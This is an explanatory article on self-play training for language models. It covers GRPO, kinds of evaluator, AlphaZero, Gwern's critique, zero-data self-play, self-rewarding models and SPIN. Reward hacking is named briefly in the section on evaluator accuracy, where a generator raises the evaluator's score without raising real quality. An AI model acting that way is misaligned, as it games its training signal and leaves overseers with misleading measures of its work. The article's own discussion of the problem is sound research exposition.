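# Self-play between large language models and the role of evaluator strength

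## Generators, evaluators and training signals

In self-play, an AI model trains with tasks, opponents or grades that come from itself or from copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Self-play became famous through board games. As *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) recounts, AlphaGo and AlphaZero showed that a program could reach superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human supervision.

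Researchers now apply self-play to large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, partly because training material is running short. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that developers are exhausting the best human-written sources and that models will have to generate more of their own training experience. In one common form of self-play, a single model acts as both a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. In another, the model writes several answers to a question and then grades them itself. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the model takes different roles, fixed rules determine how each role did, and training updates the model on those results.

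In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of the wider field, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a loop as self-improvement even if it includes outside checking programs or a separate teacher model, as long as it runs without people annotating and correcting along the way.

Distillation, another common way of training on machine-made text, transfers a skill that a stronger model already has by copying that model's outputs. Self-play works without a stronger model to copy, so any gain has to come from telling the model's better attempts from its worse ones.

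Self-play training involves a generator and an evaluator. The generator is the model being trained, also called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, and the evaluator is whatever scores its outputs. A better evaluator may not always produce a better generator. In adversarial training, one network produces samples while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the first can stop receiving a useful training signal once the second becomes nearly perfect. How far this applies to language models depends on how scores are used to update the generator and on what makes an evaluator "good".

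### From a score to an update

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

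P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. To write text, the computer draws one token at a time according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, adjusts the network so that text people wrote becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning has no text to copy. The model writes an answer, the evaluator returns a number, and training has to turn that number into an adjustment of the network's parameters. The usual tool is the policy gradient, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives from the quantity that training tries to raise, the expected reward. That quantity is a sum over every possible answer of the answer's probability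 times its reward. Nobody can compute the sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and this identity turns the slope of the whole sum into an average over answers drawn from the model, which a computer can estimate from a handful of samples:

update ∝ average of (R − b) × ∇ log P(y | x)

Here ∇ log P(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make answer y to prompt x more likely, R is the reward, and b is a baseline, roughly the reward to expect on that prompt. The difference R − b is the advantage. The update makes the sampled answer more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. A reward of 0.7 therefore makes an answer more likely if the baseline is 0.4, but less likely if it is 0.9. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer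 makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

The evaluator enters this formula only through the number R. The formula doesn't use the evaluator's derivatives, so the evaluator can be a neural network, a program or a person. Adversarial training in its original form works differently, and much of the later argument depends on this difference.

Training methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. PPO, an older standard method, trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use that network. In GRPO, the generator answers the same question several times (64 in the paper's runs). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage.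 GRPO also limits how far an update can shift probabilities, and in its original form it penalises drift from the starting model.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question asking for the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. One answer ends in 77 and three end in something else, so an automatic checker returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the right answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The update makes every token of the right answer more likely, including any clumsy steps, and every token of the wrong answers less likely, including any sound steps. Other splits of the group work out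 as follows.

| Right answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

The top and bottom rows produce no update. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove an exact version of this in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With right-or-wrong rewards, if k of G answers are right, the update equals the standard deviation √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. An evenly split group therefore changes the model most, and a unanimous group, with all answers right or all wrong, does not change it. Unanimous groups are common. If a model solves a problem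 5% of the time, a group of four attempts will be unanimous about 81% of the time, nearly always because all four are wrong. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

The division by the standard deviation is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping it, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the objection with a group of answers that splits seven to one. It argues that because the standard deviation is small, dividing by it inflates the advantages on a question that is almost settled. This is clearly true of the lone dissenting answer, whose advantage is about 2.65 in size, against 1 for any answer in a four-four split. It is less clear for the group as a whole. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the seven-one group still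 gets a smaller update than the even one, 0.33 against 0.50. Without the division the figures would be 0.11 and 0.25, so the division narrows the relative difference between the groups. Lambert adds a reason to want this, since a question with one success among many failures may be the hard case from which the model has most to learn.

### Kinds of evaluator

Several kinds of evaluator can produce the number R, and their names overlap in the literature. The table gives each name a single meaning.

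| Evaluator | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | The generator's outputs set against reference outputs, such as human or teacher text | A score for how much an output resembles the reference |
| Reward model | Pairs of answers in which a person or a model preferred one | One number per answer |
| Judge | Often nothing beyond a language model's general training, plus written instructions; sometimes extra training in grading | A verdict or a score, often with reasons |
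| Verifier | Nothing, if it is a proof checker or test suite; answers labelled right or wrong, if it is a trained model | Right or wrong, or a probability of being right |

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It is trained using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). A lead of two points means about an 88% chance of winning. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. Training raises the probability of the preferences that people expressed.

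A discriminator for text can use the same formula as a reward model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model whose inner workings they could not see. Their discriminator learned from pairs, as a reward model does, but the "preferred" answer was always the teacher's and the "rejected" one always the student's. The label therefore records who wrote the answer, and a high score indicates a good answer only if the teacher writes better answers than the student. Developers typically train a reward model once and then freeze it, while Chi and colleagues kept updating the discriminator as the student changed. Although the training is adversarial, the method is distillation by the definition above, since a stronger teacher supplies the reference. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial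 Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which builds on the method, traces the use of a discriminator's score as a reward to adversarial imitation learning in 2016.

Language-model judges are the easiest evaluators to set up because no one has to collect preference data for them. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that instructs a model to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, and choose one or declare a tie. Judges are somewhat less reliable, however. Lambert reports that they tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on benchmarks for reward models.

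Verifiers are the strictest kind of evaluator. For mathematics, a verifier may extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. For code, it may run the program against tests and give a reward of 1 only if all of them pass. Such a check is reliable within its scope, but it ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores 1 and a nearly perfect derivation with a slip in the last line scores 0. A trained verifier estimates the chance that an answer is right and can be wrong. *Hallucination Self-Play* notes that most self-play research has stayed with mathematics and code because automatic verifiers exist there. Self-play on essays and conversation has to use other kinds of evaluator.

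### What "a strong evaluator" can mean

One meaning of evaluator strength is accuracy, or how correctly the evaluator ranks outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of output pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as their true quality would. This share depends on which pairs are tested. Benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, but during training the evaluator scores only what the current generator writes, so an evaluator that ranks benchmark answers well may rank the generator's outputs badly. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Reward variance, a separate property, is the spread of scores among the outputs a generator is likely to produce. When accuracy is low, training is prone to reward hacking, in which the generator raises the evaluator's score without raising the quality the score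 was meant to measure.

A discriminator is near-optimal when it scores the reference text above the generator's text almost every time. It can do this without judging quality. If every teacher answer opened with a one-line summary and no student answer did, the discriminator could separate them by that habit alone. Near-optimality also depends on the generator, and can disappear as the generator's text comes to resemble the reference. Chi and colleagues suspect that their discriminator distinguished student answers from teacher answers too easily early in training when the student had not first been trained on the teacher's answers.

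In the remaining sense, a stronger evaluator is one that is more capable than the generator at the task itself, as when a large model grades a small one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit with the generation-verification gap. This is the average quality of the generator's answers after keeping or upweighting those the evaluator rates highly, minus their original average quality. If a generator is right 40% of the time and the answers that pass the evaluator's filter are right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points. Within a single model, the gap is the amount by which the model is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. When Song and colleagues had models grade one another's answers, the gap grew with the evaluator's capability and shrank with the generator's. The evaluator does not strictly need to be more capable, however, since the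 gap can be positive when one model fills both roles.

An evaluator can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. GPT-5.1 is clearly more capable than the small open models that researchers usually train in such loops. Yet when Yu and colleagues used it to judge 150 comparisons built around misleading length, formatting or tone, it was right 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Because the comparisons were chosen to mislead, this figure doesn't estimate its general accuracy. A written rubric raised its accuracy to 75%, while GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, reached 83% with a rubric.

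The claim that an evaluator can be too strong for its generator depends on what "strong" means, and evidence for one version does not settle the others. If it means near-optimal discrimination, the claim is that learning stalls once the evaluator can always tell the generator's text from the reference. The theorem from adversarial training addresses this version. If it means accuracy, the claim is that an evaluator that ranks answers more correctly can slow learning. If it means a lead in ability, the claim is that a weak model learns less from an expert grader than from one nearer its own level.

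## Where improvement comes from in self-play, in games and in language

In chess and Go the evaluator is perfect, because the rules decide who won. Self-play has had its greatest successes in board games, which suggests that accurate evaluation does not on its own hold a generator back. But games also supply other things that a language model has to find elsewhere.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by starting from random play against itself, without studying any human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, a forecast of the result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), though both outputs are meaningless before training.

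Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search instead of just playing the move the network rates most likely. The search tries out many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. When a continuation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates v there, and the search includes this estimate in the running average of every move along the path. Moves that keep leading to good positions get more visits. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability, π, and the program uses these probabilities to pick its move.

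Suppose there are three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search runs 1,000 continuations, discovers that the favourite loses a piece four moves later, and ends with 200, 700 and 100 visits. The search probabilities are then 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules return a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss, in which the sum runs over the possible moves:

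loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Minimizing the squared difference moves the forecast towards the actual result. Minimizing the sum moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In the example, the sum adds 1.18 to the loss before training and would add its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term penalizes large parameter values. The updated network then plays the next games. Its search starts from better estimates, and its opponent, being the same network, has improved by the same amount.

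AlphaZero uses a game's result only to train its forecast of the outcome. It learns which moves to play from the search, which provides a separate target at every position. A policy gradient would instead give every move in the game the same reward.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the self-play games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer world champion, after four hours, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. The training method works across games, but as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

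*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, measures how much search contributed to the play of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The gap shows that search was still finding much better moves than those the network rated most probable.

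Self-play worked in backgammon long before it was applied to language models. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the game by choosing the moves for both sides. After each move, training shifted the network's earlier forecasts of the outcome towards its latest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The first games, played at random, could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. A later version, with hand-designed features and a shallow search, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

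### What a game supplies

A board game can be simulated exactly, so a search can try any line of play and compute the resulting position. Generating more experience requires only more computation. Tesauro contrasted this with financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

The rules are also an exact evaluator, but only of finished games. During a game, AlphaZero relies on v, a learned estimate that can be wrong. Because every game ends in a true result, errors in v are soon corrected.

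Self-play also gives the program an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about as often as it loses. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so the results give no basis for preferring one attempt to another, even if the evaluator is perfectly accurate. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits on average.

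Training against a matched opponent can fail, however, if the program explores only a few kinds of position. Tesauro thought that TD-Gammon owed part of its success to the dice, which forced it into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program might settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Tesauro suggested adding randomness from outside, and AlphaZero does this by adding noise to the network's move probabilities.

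Self-play has much less to work with in language than in games. A computer can easily simulate writing a text, but not what happens when someone follows the advice in it. Rules can determine whether a sum is right, but not whether an essay is good. And although a language model can easily be copied, the two copies need something to compete over. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, raised this last problem in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Self-play had interested him because it offered a way to create models using only computation, without data. But he called contests between agents "too narrow" because they mainly teach negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought self-play was now used in related forms, such as models debating each other and judges being rewarded for finding mistakes.

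### Four premises for language models

A language model could still improve through self-play without a game to play. The argument that it can rests on four premises:

1. The model sometimes produces something better than its usual output.
2. Something can tell which outputs are better.
3. Training on those outputs makes them usual.
4. After the update, there is still room to do it again.

In Go, the better output comes from search. A language model can get better output by sampling repeatedly. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and if it never succeeds, more attempts won't help. Sampling is weaker than AlphaZero's search because the attempts are independent, whereas each continuation in a tree search builds on the earlier ones. Language models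 can use tree search too. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* found that it substantially improved their play in chess, Connect Four and Hex, even without an outside game engine. But these are games, where moves and wins are clearly defined.

When no program can check the outputs, a judge or reward model has to decide which are better, and it makes mistakes. Some arithmetic suggests that this evaluator doesn't have to be very good, at least when its mistakes are random.

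Suppose the evaluator accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and the model then learns to produce exactly the mix of answers that the evaluator accepted. The odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, change as follows:

new odds = old odds × a / b

Even a mediocre evaluator, one that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, doubles the odds of a correct answer in each round. A model that starts at 5% correct would reach 9.5% after one round, 17% after two and 30% after three.

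Real training copies the accepted answers less perfectly, but there is good evidence that it can make rare good outputs common. The AlphaGo Zero network began with random moves, and after training it rated 3,055 without search. That is almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, which rated 3,144 with search. In language, *Mastering Board Games* trained a model to write out a search tree as part of its own text.

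Room to repeat is the most doubtful of the four, because an evaluator's mistakes are usually not random. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are right, 1% are wrong in a way that the evaluator always accepts, and 94% are wrong in ways that it always rejects. If the model learns to copy the accepted answers perfectly, its accuracy rises to 83% after one round. A second round changes nothing, because the evaluator now accepts everything the model writes, including the remaining errors. If the evaluator caught only half of the 94% each time, the model would need more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

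A perfect evaluator avoids those errors, but the updates still stop once the model gets every answer right, because all the answers in each group then receive the same score. Training can continue only with harder problems, so some systems train a proposer alongside the solver to supply them. AlphaZero gets harder problems automatically because its opponent keeps improving.

### Gwern's objection

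The writer Gwern pressed this point in the comments on *Planning in LLMs*, a post on the LessWrong forum that drew lessons for language models from the AlphaGo programs. The exchange took place around the end of 2023, when rumours about OpenAI's Q* project prompted discussion of whether language models could learn to plan. The post suggested that a language model might learn from scratch, without human text, if another language model ranked its outputs.

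Gwern replied that anyone proposing such a scheme has to answer the question "where does improvement come from?" He accepted two possible sources: the loop can bring in new data, or it can use computation to find something out and then train the model to produce the result directly. In AlphaZero these are the same, because the simulator contains everything relevant to Go, so running it more also collects more data. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own simulator. Gwern thought this could work too, provided the program sometimes played real games to correct errors in what it had learned.

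He found neither source in the post's suggestion. The new model would get no facts that the ranking model lacked, and there was no long deliberation to turn into habit. He expected the new model to learn almost nothing except how to produce some peculiar gibberish that the ranking model happened to score highly.

Another commenter defended a more modest loop, arguing that it should produce gains as long as recognising a good output is easier than producing one. In the commenter's example, a model learns to recover from its own errors by taking a valid piece of reasoning, inserting a mistake, and then practising finding and repairing it. The repair can be checked against the original reasoning, which answers the worry about the evaluator fairly well. The commenter accepted that the gains would be limited, that the model would need some prior training, and that the loop would not produce a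 "ChatGPT-Zero", a chatbot that learned everything through self-play as AlphaZero learned chess.

Gwern agreed that the gains were real but said that nobody could run more than two or three rounds before the method stopped working. A model trained to produce only its better outputs soon loses the ability to tell which of those are best. For this reason, he too ruled out a ChatGPT-Zero, at least with the methods of the time.

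The two positions are compatible. Self-play starts to improve a model because the model is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them, and losing that advantage would explain why the improvement stops. The positions differ on how long the advantage lasts. Researchers have since measured this advantage as the generation-verification gap.

The limit of two or three rounds now looks too pessimistic as a general rule. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single 30-billion-parameter model wrote training environments as programs and learned to solve them, and the environments were still changing after 384 training steps. On eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning, it averaged 5.3 points more than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. A training step is much smaller than one of Gwern's rounds, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable,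 but the model did sustain its training on tasks it produced itself.

This result does not undermine Gwern's question, because the question can be answered for *SPADE*. The model bases its environments on documents from a large text corpus, which provide new data, and a computer runs the environments, which produces results the model did not have to guess. Liu and colleagues found that the documents were critical to success. They say that self-play without such material cannot pose challenges beyond the model's own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors.

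### Self-play from zero data

The most direct test of the ChatGPT-Zero idea came in September 2026. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks from random parameters without any human text, images or sound. One network, the proposer (the paper calls it the generator), writes short computer programs. The other, the learner, receives each program's output as a string of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) and learns to predict each byte from the ones before it.

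The programs run on a simple universal Turing machine, a computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Its language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so the proposer can begin by writing random programs.

The difficulty lies in rewarding the proposer. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding it for output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by printing random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. They settled on a reward for output that would take the learner further in the direction in which it has been moving:

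reward = | ∇L(y) · P(θ_past − θ_now) |

L(y) is the learner's prediction loss on the output y, and ∇L(y) is the direction of parameter change that would raise this loss fastest. θ_now is the learner's current set of parameters, and θ_past is the set it had halfway through the run so far. P scales each parameter by the training algorithm's current step size for it. If the learner already predicts the output well, ∇L(y) is close to zero and so is the reward. If the output is noise, ∇L(y) should be unrelated to the recent change in the learner's parameters, and the reward should again be small. The reward is large when learning from the output would continue the learner's recent progress.

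The researchers tested the learner on real data it had never trained on. The scores below are in bits per byte, for learners with one million parameters. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly among all 256 bytes scores 8. In the "shuffled" runs, the researchers gave each round's rewards to the wrong programs.

| Test data | Self-play | Shuffled rewards | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
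| C source code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Something useful clearly transfers from the programs to real data, since scores improve on everything except random bytes, which are unpredictable and stay at 8 bits. But the score on text is still poor. At 5.34 bits, the learner is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely bytes, so it is far from being able to write English.

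Self-play beats the shuffled runs on every kind of real data in the table, which Cowsik and colleagues take as evidence that the rewards have to go to the right programs. But the shuffled runs still achieve about 60% to 85% of self-play's improvement over random programs, so much of the benefit may come from other parts of the loop, such as replaying old programs and making small changes to them.

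The proposer's programs kept getting more useful as its training continued. The researchers trained new learners from scratch on equal amounts of data from successive stages of the proposer's training, and the learners given programs from later stages predicted text, audio and images better. The proposer also found mathematical patterns that random search would have missed. By round 512, after roughly half a million new programs, it had written some that print Fibonacci-like sequences, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, while a random sample of 164 million programs contained none.

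Across larger models and longer runs, the prediction loss followed a power law in the amount of computation C:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

More computation cannot lower the loss below E. For web text, the exponent α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the loss above E. Earlier work that trained directly on text reported exponents between 0.048 and 0.099, which correspond to reductions of about 10% and 20%. The exponent describes how fast the loss approaches E, and Cowsik and colleagues expect E to be higher for a model that never sees real data, so the larger exponent doesn't mean that self-play is better than text for learning text.

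The result has further limits. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the model in *SPADE*. The researchers trained the models without real data, but used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Training on strings from randomly generated grammars, a much simpler source of artificial data, gave better results on text and code but worse results on images, music and speech.

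In answer to Gwern, the paper shows that self-play from random parameters can teach a network something useful about real text. It also fits his prediction that a working scheme would look more like a mathematical game than like one language model ranking another. Here the universal machine is an exact simulator, and the true next byte is always available to check the learner's prediction. The improvement comes from computation used to search the space of programs.

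The method cannot supply facts about the world. A program may happen to print a sequence structured like a sentence, but nothing in the loop could establish which city is the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues accept this and see self-play as a possible preparation for ordinary training. They trained a model of 24.4 million parameters on real data, starting either from random parameters or from those reached at the end of a self-play run. With the self-play start, training levelled off after 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million, and after 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million. These savings exclude the computation spent on self-play, and the difference in prediction loss had become much smaller by the end of training.

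## Models that grade their own answers

Gwern doubted that a language model could learn much from another one that ranked its outputs. In January 2024, soon after that exchange, two papers reported gains from training loops in which a single model played both roles. In the first, the model grades its own answers and trains on the grades. In the second, SPIN, the model learns to prefer reference answers to those of its previous version. Newer methods have overtaken both, but much of the later work addresses the ways in which these two loops stop producing a useful training signal.

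Both methods learn from pairs of answers. The first uses direct preference optimization (DPO), and SPIN uses a close relative of it. DPO trains a model on pairs in which one answer is "chosen" and the other "rejected", and it needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began:

score(y) = β × log [P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)]

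P_old is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β is a constant that sets the scale. Training then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two scores, as it does for a reward model.

### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then produced its own training data from new prompts written by a separate, fixed model. It wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair, unless the grades were equal. Training on about 4,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO)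 produced the second version of the model, which then wrote and graded the answers for about 7,000 pairs used to train the third.

| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Answer length (first version = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (fine-tuned only) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the rise. But Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts.

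More surprisingly, the judge improved without any new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading. But two rounds of self-training added only 3 points of agreement with people, compared with 13.6 from the original grading examples, which relied on human rankings.

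The method hardly improved mathematics, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third versions of the model. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and expected the gains to level off. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later adapted the idea to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

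### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, did away with grades. SPIN needs only prompts with reference answers, the same data that ordinary fine-tuning uses. In each round the old model writes its own answer y′ to every prompt x, and training teaches the new model to separate these from the reference answers y:

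loss = average of ℓ( λ log [P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)] − λ log [P_new(y′ | x) / P_old(y′ | x)] )

Here ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^−t), which shrinks as t grows, and λ takes the place of β. The formula is the DPO loss with the reference answer always chosen and the model's own answer always rejected.

Chen and colleagues derived it from a game between two players. A discriminator f(x, y) learns to give reference answers higher scores than the old model's answers. A generator then tries to earn high scores from f while paying a penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting away from the old model. The best generator has a known form:

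P(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × e^(f(x, y)/λ)

Normally the two players would be separate networks, but SPIN restricts the discriminator to functions of the form f = λ log (P_new / P_old). The best generator is proportional to P_old · e^(f/λ), which simplifies to P_new under this restriction. Training the discriminator therefore also produces the generator, without a separate training step.

The same formula explains why SPIN stops. If the old model's answers already follow the same distribution as the reference answers, any discriminator gives both groups the same average score, so the average difference is zero. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss then cannot fall below ℓ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. The old model already has this loss because all its ratios equal 1, so no update can lower it. Chen and colleagues also proved that if the two distributions differ, an update still lowers the loss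 for some λ.

At the exact minimum of each round, the new model is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × (P_data(y | x) / P_old(y | x))^(1/λ)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the first appears 80% of the time in the reference data but only 50% of the time in the model's output. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 67% after one round, 74% after two and 77% after three. It approaches 80% but never passes it, even if the first answer is right and the second is wrong, because SPIN rewards only resemblance to the reference answers.

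SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data lowered the average to 57.23, so the contrast with the model's own answers clearly helped. But the "human" answers were dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. By the definition used earlier, this was distillation, and the model could improve only to the level of OpenAI's chatbot.

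Later results also fit the idea of a ceiling. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applied SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas. On data from outside the training set, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.1% in four rounds and then stayed near 69%. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two 2024 methods, SPIN and self-rewarding, on Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuned model had a length-adjusted win rate of 8.7% against a GPT-4 model, compared with 8.9% for the best of four SPIN rounds and 19.9% for the best self-rewarding round. Self-rewarding has no fixed target, so its chosen answers can improve along with the model.

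SPIN stops improving because its discriminator can no longer distinguish the model's answers from those in the fine-tuning data. Adversarial training has the opposite problem, in which the discriminator distinguishes generated samples from real ones too easily.

### The fading contrast

Self-rewarding has a related weakness. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the two halves of a pair come to resemble each other. The DPO update shows why this matters:

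update ∝ β × (1 − p) × [∇ log P(chosen) − ∇ log P(rejected)]

Here p is the current estimate of the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. Each round starts with a fresh frozen copy, so at the start every score is zero, p is ½, and the factor 1 − p is not small. The bracket is the difference between two directions in which the parameters could move, and it shrinks if the two answers would move them in nearly the same direction. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. When those representations are nearly identical, the update is therefore close to zero, similar to GRPO, where a unanimous group produces no update.

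They then measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds of self-rewarding, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the update, so it does not show that training had to stop there, and the length-adjusted win rate kept rising, from 13.3% to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. At least over four rounds, the shrinking difference is better understood as a growing inefficiency than as a collapse.

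The remedy takes the chosen and rejected answers in each pair from models at different stages of training. In the first phase, the current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all 14. The chosen answer is the current model's best, and the rejected answer is the lowest-graded of the 14, often one from the original model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. In the second phase, the future model writes seven answers, and its best one replaces the chosen answer if it gets a higher grade. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

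The table gives length-adjusted win rates for each method's best round. The temporal version ran for two rounds and ordinary self-rewarding for four, to equalise the computation.

| Base model | Fine-tuned only | Self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
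| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

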